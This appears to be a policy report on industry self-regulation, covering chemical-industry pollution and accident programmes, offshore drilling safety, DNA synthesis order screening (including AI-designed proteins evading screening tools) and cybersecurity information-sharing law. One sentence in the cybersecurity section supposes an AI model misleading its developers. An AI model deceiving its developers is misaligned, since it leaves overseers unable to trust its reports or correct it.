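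Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Under its policy, the association could expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

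### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that US factories emit. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the size of spill that requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year, and scored each plant on the difference:

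relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next. A firm that kept pace with similar firms showed no improvement on this measure.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. Total emissions followed a similar pattern. After 1990 the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while the average member cut its emissions only about 2 points a year faster. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so members did improve, but these comparisons show no benefit from membership.

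Firms chose whether to join, which could bias these comparisons in either direction. The programme may look worse than it is if it attracts firms that find pollution hard to cut and want advice or protection from criticism, and better if it attracts firms that already plan to clean up and want the publicity. To address this, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimated effect was still negative, but no longer statistically significant. They concluded that there was good reason to doubt that the programme helped, and weaker reason to think it did harm.

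Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried a different solution, using data on 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains that they weren't satisfied with the before-and-after comparison because it relied on the few plants whose status changed and on output figures that plants reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

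To solve this, the researchers looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but didn't directly affect how much a particular plant polluted. Suppose Dow Chemical has a plant in New Jersey that faces strong local pressure over pollution. That may persuade Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant. Pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect the Louisiana plant's pollution, so any difference there probably reflects the programme. The method fails if lessons from New Jersey make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. For firms with only one plant, the researchers used other predictors of joining, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

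They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to roughly four years of lost progress. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% cut to a 12% increase. The safer conclusion is that none of the studies in this series found the reduction the programme promised.

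### Fewer accidents, perhaps

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. They studied 304 accidents that each killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, but members also tended to run larger plants in more polluting branches of the industry.

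To account for the fact that firms chose whether to join the programme, the researchers used a feature of US air pollution law. Firms that emitted mainly "hazardous air pollutants" had to install controls whether they joined or not, so the programme's pollution code cost them little extra and they were more likely to join. The researchers argued that these controls, such as incinerators for waste gases, had no direct effect on explosions or falls. The table gives their estimates for members' plants.

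| Serious accidents a year per 100 member plants | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Involving process safety or breaches related to the programme's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal (difference not statistically significant) | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The often-quoted 69% reduction comes from the estimated fall from 4.31 to 1.32 accidents per 100 plants. This looks too large, because it implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The estimates also contradict each other, because accidents involving process safety or code breaches are a subset of all accidents and can't be more frequent. The main results were significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme lowered the estimated reduction from 2.99 accidents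 per 100 plants to 0.66, though even the smaller reduction would be worthwhile if it is real.

The benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms caught up.

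A plausible reason why the same programme could reduce accidents but not pollution is that accidents cost the company money through damage, lawsuits and insurance, and workers have their own reasons to prevent them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that more attention from senior managers can improve safety fairly cheaply. The programme encouraged this attention by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and the law left several of the chemicals unregulated, so a company could spend a lot and see no return. Peer pressure seems to work better when it draws executives' attention to something already in their interest.

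The programme may also have achieved its original aim of protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms increased after a major industry crisis and fell after the programme began. This helped the members but may have weakened the programme. Rees thought nuclear companies policed one another because an accident at one would hurt them all. If outsiders stop blaming every chemical company for one company's accident, the others have less reason to police it.

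### What outside certification changed

Critics had long doubted that members kept their promises. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and few of those answered every question. The ACC introduced a peer review process in 1996, but reviewers did not look for violations of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

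In 2002 the ACC approved mandatory certification by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to obtain its first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Auditors visited company headquarters and plants. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

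Two studies tested the effect of the change by comparing members with non-members before and after 2005. If members improved more than non-members after 2005, certification probably helped.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies covered 1996 to 2010 and accounted for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They can't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

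The result suggests that self-assessment was not the programme's main fault. A 2013 draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, offers two possible explanations for the result. First, auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but the standard set no limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. Second, government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, which left less for certification to add.

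King and Lenox had called for "informed outsiders" who could both check performance and impose penalties, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could for INPO. The ACC provided the checking, but a company could lose its certificate or its membership and still stay in business.

### Deepwater Horizon and the safety institute

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. Four months earlier, another Transocean crew had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea. Transocean prepared a presentation and a written warning about it, but neither reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. This failure happened within one company, whereas before TWA 514 and Three Mile Island, warnings had failed to pass between companies.

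In January 2011, a presidential commission recommended both stronger government regulation and an industry-run safety institute. Its main model for the institute was INPO, although Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe the institute as modelled on Responsible Care. The commission also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. API lobbied against new safety rules, and it wrote its technical standards by consensus, which made it hard to demand much of the weakest companies.

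API announced the Center for Offshore Safety two months later.

| | What the commission recommended | What the industry built |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A body separate from API | A centre within API, in the part that handles standards and certification |
| Membership | Commitment across the industry, with support from chief executives and boards | Voluntary membership, at first aimed at companies working in deep water |
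| Inspection | Audits by the institute's own staff and experts on loan from other companies | Audits by outside firms that the centre accredits and the audited company hires |
| Penalties | Pressure from boards and insurers, who would see each company's audit score | Loss of a certificate or of membership, neither of which a company needs in order to drill |

API had reason to keep the centre in-house, because it already employed people who could write standards and accredit auditors, so the centre could start work quickly. Members also share incident reports and safety performance measures with the centre, which combines and publishes them without naming companies. This lets the industry share lessons like the one from the North Sea. But unlike INPO, the centre can't send in its own reviewers or take a bad result to a company's directors and insurer.

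The companies also had less financial reason than nuclear utilities to give it that power. They didn't have to help pay for the damage from BP's spill, as reactor owners would after a large nuclear accident, and they competed with one another for leases, crews and contracts. The spill did hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, because the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months afterward.

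### A safety rule with a regulator behind it

API had published a voluntary recommended practice for safety management in the 1990s. In October 2010 the Interior Department made it compulsory for every company operating in federal waters through the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule. Operators had to comply by November 2011. The rule requires them to analyse hazards, control changes to equipment and procedures, train workers, investigate incidents and audit the whole system every three years.

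A 2013 revision gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required an accredited outside auditor to lead each audit. The operator sends the results and a plan for correcting any faults to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the regulator created in the reorganisation after the spill. BSEE later recognised the Center for Offshore Safety as the body that accredits these auditors.

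This arrangement lends the centre some of BSEE's authority, much as INPO gains authority when the NRC accepts its accreditation of training. It also backs the audits with penalties, since BSEE can fine an operator or stop its work. The weakness is that auditors mainly examine a company's management system, and that company chooses and pays them. Responsible Care's certification worked in a similar way and had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

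The SEMS rule applied to all operators at once, so nobody can test its effect the way economists tested that certification. The government also tightened its rules on well design and blowout preventers, the large valves that seal a well in an emergency, at about the same time. A National Academies committee judged in 2023 that offshore safety in the Gulf had improved since 2010, though unevenly. It is hard to say how much of that improvement is due to SEMS, and harder still to say how much is due to the centre.

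### SafeOCS and the missing near misses

BSEE also tried to copy aviation's protected reporting. Since 2015 companies and workers have been able to report near misses to SafeOCS, a system run by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which has no power over offshore drilling. A federal confidentiality law stops the statistics bureau from giving BSEE anything that identifies a reporter, and bars the use of reports for enforcement. An employee who discloses protected information can face up to five years in prison.

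On paper this protection is stronger than that of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but few people used the voluntary channel at first. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA may avoid a suspended licence, whereas most rig workers have no federal licence to protect. Many have more to fear from their employer. In a survey of Transocean crew weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, cited by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A statistics agency's promise of secrecy may not reassure someone whose supervisor could guess who filed the report.

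SafeOCS later invited companies to submit the safety data they already collected, so workers didn't have to file separate reports. A small group of operators joined, including some of the largest. This gave the analysts more data, but left out many smaller companies, whose problems may be different.

Reporting was much more widespread where the law required it. A 2016 rule made operators report failures of blowout preventers and related equipment, and BSEE directed these reports to SafeOCS. Eighteen of the 25 operators with active rigs in the Gulf reported failures in 2017, more than 1,000 in total. Some of the other seven may have had nothing to report. The reports help engineers find weak components, but the number of reports can't show whether serious accidents became less likely.

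### Do poor performers join for cover?

To explain Responsible Care's poor results, King and Lenox suggested that a programme with no power to expel members may attract companies that want its good name without doing the work. Membership makes good and bad companies look alike, and a company facing a lawsuit can cite its membership as evidence that it took care.

Some evidence fits this explanation. Members polluted more than similar non-members in 1990, and they were concentrated in dirtier branches of the industry. In the draft of the pollution study, the gap between members and other firms shrank by at least three-quarters once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for firms' choice to join, which suggests that much of the gap came from which firms belonged. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) describes a comparison of four trade association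 programmes covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. Only the programmes that avoided attracting heavy polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. The explanation predicts this pattern, but four programmes are too few to show that expulsion made the difference.

The timing fits less well, because most of the 1990 members already belonged to the trade association when it imposed the programme on them. They can't have joined in the 1980s to get cover from it. Large chemical companies had other reasons to belong, such as lobbying. They may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

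The firms that joined later are a better test. Those that joined between 1991 and 1996 polluted somewhat more than comparable firms that stayed out, but so did those that left. King and Lenox did not find that dirty firms rushed to join or that clean ones left in large numbers. The draft study also found that the programme's effect was worst at cleaner plants, while the dirtiest may have improved a little. The problem seems to be respectable companies relaxing once they had joined, more than bad companies hiding among good ones. Both problems come from weak sanctions, but screening new members would do little to stop companies relaxing after they join.

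Offshore companies have little to gain from joining the Center for Offshore Safety just to look safer. Few people outside the industry have heard of it, and the law requires a safety management system and outside audits whether or not a company joins. An operator with weak safety practices is more likely to stay out and benefit from anything members do to improve the industry's reputation. Lenox calls such companies free riders and notes that a trade association can do very little about them, because it can't expel a company that never joined and antitrust law limits how far members can punish nonmembers. In the Gulf, BSEE can still inspect a nonmember's rigs and shut them down.

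## Gene synthesis: screening orders at the companies that make DNA

Biologists often buy the DNA they need instead of making it. They send a supplier the sequence they want, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. This service, called gene synthesis, speeds up work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. It could also let someone obtain the genetic material of a dangerous virus without a natural sample.

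In 2006 journalists at the Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly checked who they were. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count this among the episodes that exposed gaps in safeguards. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) Also in 2006, a US advisory board recommended focusing on the point where customers order DNA and suppliers make it.

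DNA synthesis is a chokepoint because many laboratories order DNA but far fewer companies make it, and those companies can check orders before shipping them. They also know more than most gatekeepers, because each order specifies the exact sequence the customer will receive. A seller of ephedrine, by contrast, couldn't tell from the chemical whether the customer would make cold medicine or methamphetamine. Advances in AI have increased interest in screening DNA orders. An AI model may help someone design a pathogen, but as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out, someone still has to turn the design into physical material.

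### What a supplier checks

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent American, British, international and industry standards and finds that they largely agree. A supplier should verify every customer's identity and compare every order with databases of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. If an order matches one, the supplier should also check that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it.

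The British government's version, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), asks for the customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication record or the name of their institution's biosafety officer. Suppliers should ask customers to update these details at least every 18 months, and should report an order to the police if they can't resolve their suspicions about it.

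In Kraakman's terms, the supplier is a bouncer for most orders and closer to a chaperone for the rest. The chaperone's job takes skilled staff because a match to a dangerous organism's DNA is only a reason for the supplier to ask questions. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, and a vaccine developer has good reason to order DNA from a pathogen.

### The consortium and the suppliers outside it

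Suppliers began screening in the late 2000s, when no government required it. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol. It sets rules on what counts as a match, when to investigate further and which records to keep. The companies updated it in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, and again in 2024. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes as the first from any national government.

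The consortium has long claimed that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, though their share of the number of suppliers may differ. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, which has no national screening policy, although large Chinese companies such as BGI and Tsingke take part in the consortium.

Even if the 80% figure is right, it describes where ordinary customers could buy. In the c × d × (1 − s) model, c is the share of *harmful* orders that pass through a supplier that screens, which may be lower because a buyer with bad intentions has a reason to look elsewhere. If the consortium's members refuse that buyer, they still can't make an outside supplier do the same.

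Gammack works at one of the industry's responsible makers of synthetic DNA. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

Free software has made cost a weaker excuse for not screening orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, gives away a screening tool and resources for checking customers, according to *Closing the implementation gap*. There is also an international standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that the standard doesn't oblige any country to adopt it.

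### Which rules bind, and whom

The White House's science office, OSTP, tried to use the government's buying power to get DNA suppliers to screen orders. It released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. Laboratories that took federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on April 26, 2025, with stricter requirements to follow in October 2026.

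Nine days after that first date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. It also called for stronger enforcement and for ways to cover research that receives no federal funding. The replacement took 18 months, and until then laboratories had a framework that the government had already said it would change.

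The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening came out on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the policy's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, will test the screening software and the suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the old framework.

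The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchasing. Unlike the chemical industry's certificate, a DNA supplier's certificate is worth having, because a supplier without one loses every federally funded customer.

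But a supplier with only private customers loses nothing by not screening. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and drug companies are among the largest buyers of synthetic DNA. The researchers the policy does cover are also among the least worrying customers, since they work at known institutions and have already told the government what they plan to do. Much of the policy's value therefore depends on suppliers screening everyone, which it doesn't require. Many probably will anyway, because running two sets of checks is a nuisance.

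*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, relays reactions from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the shift from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers.

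In late 2026 nobody in the United Kingdom or the European Union had a general legal duty to screen orders either.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Member companies, by their own promise | In use |
| US national policy | Federally funded life scientists, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
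| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Companies selling synthetic DNA, whoever the buyer is (S. 3741) | Not passed |
| UK guidance | All suppliers, users and machine makers in the UK, but voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Proposed in December 2025 |

Older laws apply to people who hold certain genetic material, but don't require suppliers to check orders for it. In Britain, for example, anyone who wants to keep harmful genetic material from pathogens on an official list must first notify the Home Office, and breaking that law can lead to five years in prison. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering legislation that would require screening.

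The European proposal is the most ambitious. It would let member states fine suppliers up to 5% of their annual global revenue, and it covers machines as well as orders. Negotiations on the main regulation had not fully begun in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap*. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

In June 2026, several leading DNA makers signed an open letter calling for a law to make screening mandatory, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have their own interests in such a law. Established suppliers already pay for screening and would like their competitors to pay too. AI developers count biological misuse among the risks they exchange information about, and most of the cost of screening would fall on another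 industry.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that the cost of compliance could entrench large suppliers. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) argue instead that one standard for everyone would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, and that free tools keep the cost down for small firms. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack, which nobody knows. The argument about competition doesn't depend on the estimate, and it seems right as long as the free tools are good enough to pass NIST's tests.

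### The 2025 study of AI-redesigned proteins

Most screening software checks orders for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins. AI tools for designing proteins have made this check less reliable, because they can produce a protein that looks unfamiliar but might still work like a known one. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft led the main study of this problem, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which Science published in October 2025.

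The team used computers to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and check whether four screening tools would flag the corresponding DNA. They didn't make any of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful.

The tools' performance varied widely, and the weakest flagged only 23% of the variants. After the tool makers updated their software, the four tools flagged an average of 72% of all the variants, and 97% of those that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The 23% and 97% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is one tool's result for all the variants and the second is the four tools' average for the most worrying ones. Even so, the improvement was large, and it was greatest for the most worrying variants. The updated tools missed an average of 3% of those, which is a reason not to rely on screening alone.

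How the team handled the finding may be more widely useful than the finding itself. They borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers who discover a flaw tell the software's maker before telling the public. In 2023 they began working confidentially with government bodies, DNA suppliers and the companies that make screening tools. The tool makers developed and tested updates with the team and sent them to suppliers before the paper appeared.

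Competing makers of screening tools worked together on the same danger, unlike the airlines before TWA 514, and did so before anyone is known to have exploited it. It helped that there were so few of them. Nobody had to admit to an accident either, which makes candour easier. Many suppliers rely on the same few tools, so an update to one tool can improve screening at many companies. But it can't help with a supplier that doesn't screen or never installs the update.

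The team then had to decide how much to publish, because the detail other scientists needed to check the work and build on it could also help someone misuse it. The paper describes the results in general terms. The team sorted the sensitive data and code into tiers by hazard, and IBBIS controls access to them. Anyone who wants access must explain who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved users may have to sign an agreement that limits how they use the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service going, and the terms allow material to be released later if it stops being dangerous.

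Microsoft says this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Tiered access is a reasonable compromise between publishing everything and INPO's practice of keeping its plant evaluations from the public. But it requires a small non-profit to judge strangers' intentions, makes the results slower to check, and can't stop other people from making similar discoveries.

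Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening methods may need further repairs after one round of updates, because AI systems can now carry out long tasks on their own. They work at Sentinel Bio, a funder that has championed screening, but say they might give screening lower priority if it becomes less robust than they had hoped.

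Their targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if harmful orders were spread evenly among suppliers and nobody looked for another source, meeting both targets would stop only about 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. To keep s low, they also want it to be hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with certification, because honest customers need to know which suppliers qualify.

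### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

All of this assumes that a company sees the order. A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there may be no order to check. In the model, every job that moves from a screened supplier to an unscreened machine lowers c, however good the screening software is.

The machine's manufacturer could take over the supplier's role. Under the new US policy, machines that federally funded laboratories buy may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered sales of the machines but was less strict about how they were used afterwards.

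The British guidance adds another possible chokepoint by encouraging manufacturers to design machines that run only on the manufacturer's own chemicals, much as some printers accept only the maker's ink. A manufacturer could then check the user again with each refill, even if the machine had changed hands or the laboratory had bought it before the guidance came out. This would also lock customers into one company's chemicals, which might suit manufacturers for reasons unrelated to safety. It would not affect machines that already run on chemicals anyone can buy.

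Regulators are somewhat late in addressing benchtop machines. According to 王方, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that the US policy applies only to new machines and that many are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues think these machines must be secured to meet their 2030 targets, and as far as they can tell, nobody is working on this full-time.

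## Cybersecurity: sharing centres and the laws that protect them

Cybersecurity has few chokepoints as good as the companies that make DNA. A hacker can attack a hospital from another country without a licence, and usually without ordering anything from a supplier that checks its customers. Governments have therefore relied heavily on getting potential victims to warn one another. Attackers often use the same server, software or trick against many targets, so the first victim's discovery can protect the rest if they hear about it in time.

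In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting systems such as power grids, banks and telephone networks. It encouraged industry to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector exchange information about security threats. The directive left the design to the companies but suggested modelling it partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Financial firms opened the first ISAC in 1999, and water, health care, information technology and other sectors followed. The government needed the companies' cooperation because private firms own much of the infrastructure, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* notes.

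### The path of one warning

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email attachment, and the bank's security software notices the computer contacting an unfamiliar server. A warning might then travel like this:

1. The bank's analysts record the server's address, a digital fingerprint of the malicious file and the wording of the email. Security staff call such clues indicators.
2. They remove the employee's name and any customer data, mark how widely the warning may circulate, and send it to the ISAC.
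3. The ISAC's analysts take out the bank's name, check whether other members have seen the same server, and add advice on what to do.
4. Other members block the address. They also search their old records for it, and a credit union finds that one of its computers contacted the server last week.
5. The credit union isolates that computer and tells the ISAC what the attacker did next, which the bank had no way of knowing.

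The ISAC can pass the warning to other sectors through the National Council of ISACs. It can also send the warning to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which distributes indicators in a standard format so that members' computers can act on them automatically. According to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*, the system doesn't identify an indicator's supplier to other participants unless the supplier agrees.

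NASA also removes names from pilots' reports, but a hazard such as a confusing chart remains until someone fixes it. A warning shared through the ISAC may be out of date within hours, because an attacker who learns that defenders have blocked a server can rent another, much as spammers replaced their domain names.

### Why firms would rather receive than give

The bank in this example, like a firm that reports a near miss, takes the risk while other firms get most of the benefit. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reports that companies have long worried about legal and regulatory scrutiny when they share intelligence with the government.

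Suppose an ISAC has 200 members, and a warning from one saves each of the other 199 an average of $5,000, or $995,000 in total. If the firm that shares the warning faces a 1% chance of $1 million in legal costs, its expected loss is $10,000. The total benefit is almost a hundred times that loss, but none of it goes to the firm that shared. A legal protection that cut the risk to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss to $1,000, but the firm would still gain nothing by sharing.

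So legal protection can remove an obstacle to sharing, but it can't give firms a reason to share. In a 2003 model, the economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn similarly found that firms without the right incentives break their sharing agreements and rely on other firms' security spending. An ISAC can provide some incentive, because its members know one another and may stop confiding in a firm that never contributes. A government system with hundreds of anonymous participants can't easily do this.

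### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress dealt with the legal obstacle in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of December 2015. The Act keeps sharing voluntary and protects firms that exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or with one another.

| Risk to the firm | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue a firm for monitoring its own systems or sharing indicators as the Act allows | The firm must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat |
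| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange threat information and help one another to stop attacks | Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts remain illegal |
| Public disclosure | Freedom of information and open-meeting laws don't apply to what firms share with the government under the Act | Other records of the same incident may still become public |
| Regulators | Agencies may not use shared indicators to punish a firm's lawful activities | Agencies may use them when writing security rules |

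A firm that sends indicators electronically to the federal government must generally use CISA's system to be protected from lawsuits. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) adds that sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) stresses that the Act overrides conflicting laws, including state laws, so a company's lawyers don't have to check every other statute before approving a warning.

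The protection is broad but applies only to a narrow kind of information. It clearly covers a server address or a software flaw, but it might not cover a company's report that an AI model misled its developers when no attacker was involved.

Civil liberties groups had worried that companies would hand over their customers' data. A 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which Biometric Update summarises, found that the seven lead agencies had carried out the Act's requirements, including removing personal information. This finding addresses part of the privacy concern, but doesn't show whether the sharing stopped many attacks.

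### Two lapses and three short renewals

Congress wrote the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and failed to renew it before the government shut down the next day. Since then the Act has depended on temporary funding bills.

| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force, with the renewal backdated to the original expiry |
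| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force |

The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only with limits on the agency CISA, whose past practices he regards as a threat to free speech (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Trump administration wants a straightforward renewal.

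The House's annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035, define AI and require the government to keep its real-time sharing system running, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's version has no such renewal. In early December 2026, the Act was due to expire on December 11. Negotiators were discussing another temporary funding bill, to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. All three earlier renewals came in funding bills, so this one might include a fourth.

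It is hard to tell how much damage the lapses did. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judges that the first had little effect on actual sharing. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that repeated expiry undermines the certainty companies need. They may both be right, because during a six-week gap firms could keep sharing under their existing ISAC agreements and expect Congress to restore the law, as it did. But firms would be less likely to build a new sharing system, and their lawyers less likely to approve one, if its legal basis might lapse every few months.

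The industry's claims for the Act are also hard to test. Wiley Rein says the Act enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. The companies and the FBI did cooperate, but they had strong reasons to do so even without the Act.

### More indicators, little context

Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA's predecessor opened to companies in 2016, shows that few organisations may share information when a law removes the obstacles to sharing but gives them no motive. By mid-2018, about 190 companies and other organisations outside the federal government were receiving indicators from it, but only six were supplying any.

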